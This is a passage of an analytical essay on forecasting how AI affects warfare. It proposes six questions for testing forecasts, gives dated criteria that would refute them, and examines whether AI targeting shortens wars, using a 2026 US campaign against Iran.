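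Whichever side wins, a company's contract is a weak basis for predicting that people will stay in control. The contract covers only that company's models, the company can't see whether the Pentagon is complying, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The Pentagon's statement that it doesn't want such weapons is also weak evidence about what it would do if it were losing a war. Churchill relied on Germany to show similar restraint with its submarines, but that restraint did not last.

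### Six questions to ask of a forecast

The older cases suggest a test for any prediction about what AI will do to war:

1. Does it separate what the technology can do from the effect that is supposed to follow?
2. What will the opponent do in reply?
3. Which complements, such as training, data or other weapons, are still missing?
4. Which rule does it assume that people will keep?
5. Who gains if others believe it?
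6. What observation, by what date, would show that it was wrong?

Forecasters who stand to gain from a prediction can still be right, but their forecasts need more careful checking. Wang, for example, founded Scale AI, which developed an AI command system for the American military. Readers should know this when they judge his argument about sabotage, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

It is usually hardest to say what would refute these predictions, because most of them have no date. The tests below are examples of what their supporters could commit to.

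| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI gives one country a decisive advantage. | By the end of 2031, rivals have matched each major military AI system within about a year. |
| AI causes unintended escalation. | By the end of 2031, countries that both use autonomous weapons have clashed several times, and investigators have traced no escalation to software. |
| AI makes war less deadly. | By the end of 2031, independent counts from at least three campaigns show no fewer civilian deaths than in similar campaigns without AI. |
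| AI exposes hidden nuclear forces. | By the end of 2036, nuclear powers still rely on the same submarines and mobile launchers and have not put their forces on higher alert. |

These tests are imperfect. A government might, for example, keep its submarines at sea out of habit even if an enemy could find them. But if forecasters write down a test beforehand, they can't later change what their forecast meant without others noticing.

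### Does AI targeting shorten wars?

The claim that AI targeting shortens wars assumes that AI helps forces find and strike targets faster, for which there is good evidence, and that the enemy stops fighting sooner as a result. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Suppose they would have needed twice as long without AI. The software then shortened the bombing by 38 days, but working through the target list did not end the war, so the war was not shortened by the same amount.

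Iran's reply was one reason. An enemy that loses its bases can disperse its launchers, put out decoys or turn to tactics that bombing can't easily stop, such as threatening oil tankers. It can also feed false data to the attacker's targeting software. If it has similar software, both sides may find it too dangerous to move, and the war may get longer. Drones have already had something like this effect in Ukraine.

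Faster targeting also depends on things that target-ranking software doesn't supply. It needs up-to-date intelligence, enough bombs, and people with time to check the results. Above all, it needs some way to turn damage into a settlement, such as troops who can take ground or an offer the enemy might accept.

The prediction usually assumes that a person will approve every strike and that this will not slow the campaign much. If armed forces keep to that rule and check each strike properly, approval will limit their speed. If they drop it, they can strike faster but may make more mistakes, and civilian deaths can make an enemy less willing to settle. The prediction also assumes that the enemy will keep to some limits. An attack on neutral shipping or a neighbouring country could bring others into the war and lengthen it.

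Companies that sell targeting software and air forces that want larger budgets gain if people believe the software shortens wars. A political leader who wants to start a war gains even more, because voters accept a short war more easily than a long one. Critics have interests too, since a company that refuses some military work may attract customers and staff who approve.

The last step is to choose what to observe and by what date. In March 2026 a supporter of the claim could have said there was an 80 per cent chance that the fighting with Iran would be over by the end of August. It wasn't over by then, so the forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent. One war can't refute a claim about wars in general, and Iran might have held out longer against slower bombing. A fairer test would take all wars between states that begin by the end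 of 2035 and in which one side uses AI to choose most of its air targets, and compare their lengths with those of similar earlier wars. There may be only a few such wars, and the countries with the best AI will often be the stronger side anyway, which would make AI look more effective than it is.

The narrower claim that AI shortens the planning of an air campaign is plausible, and armed forces could test it much sooner. They could give the software to some planning teams and not to others in the same campaign, then compare how long each team takes to prepare a strike and how often later checks find a mistake. The results would not show whether AI brings peace any sooner.
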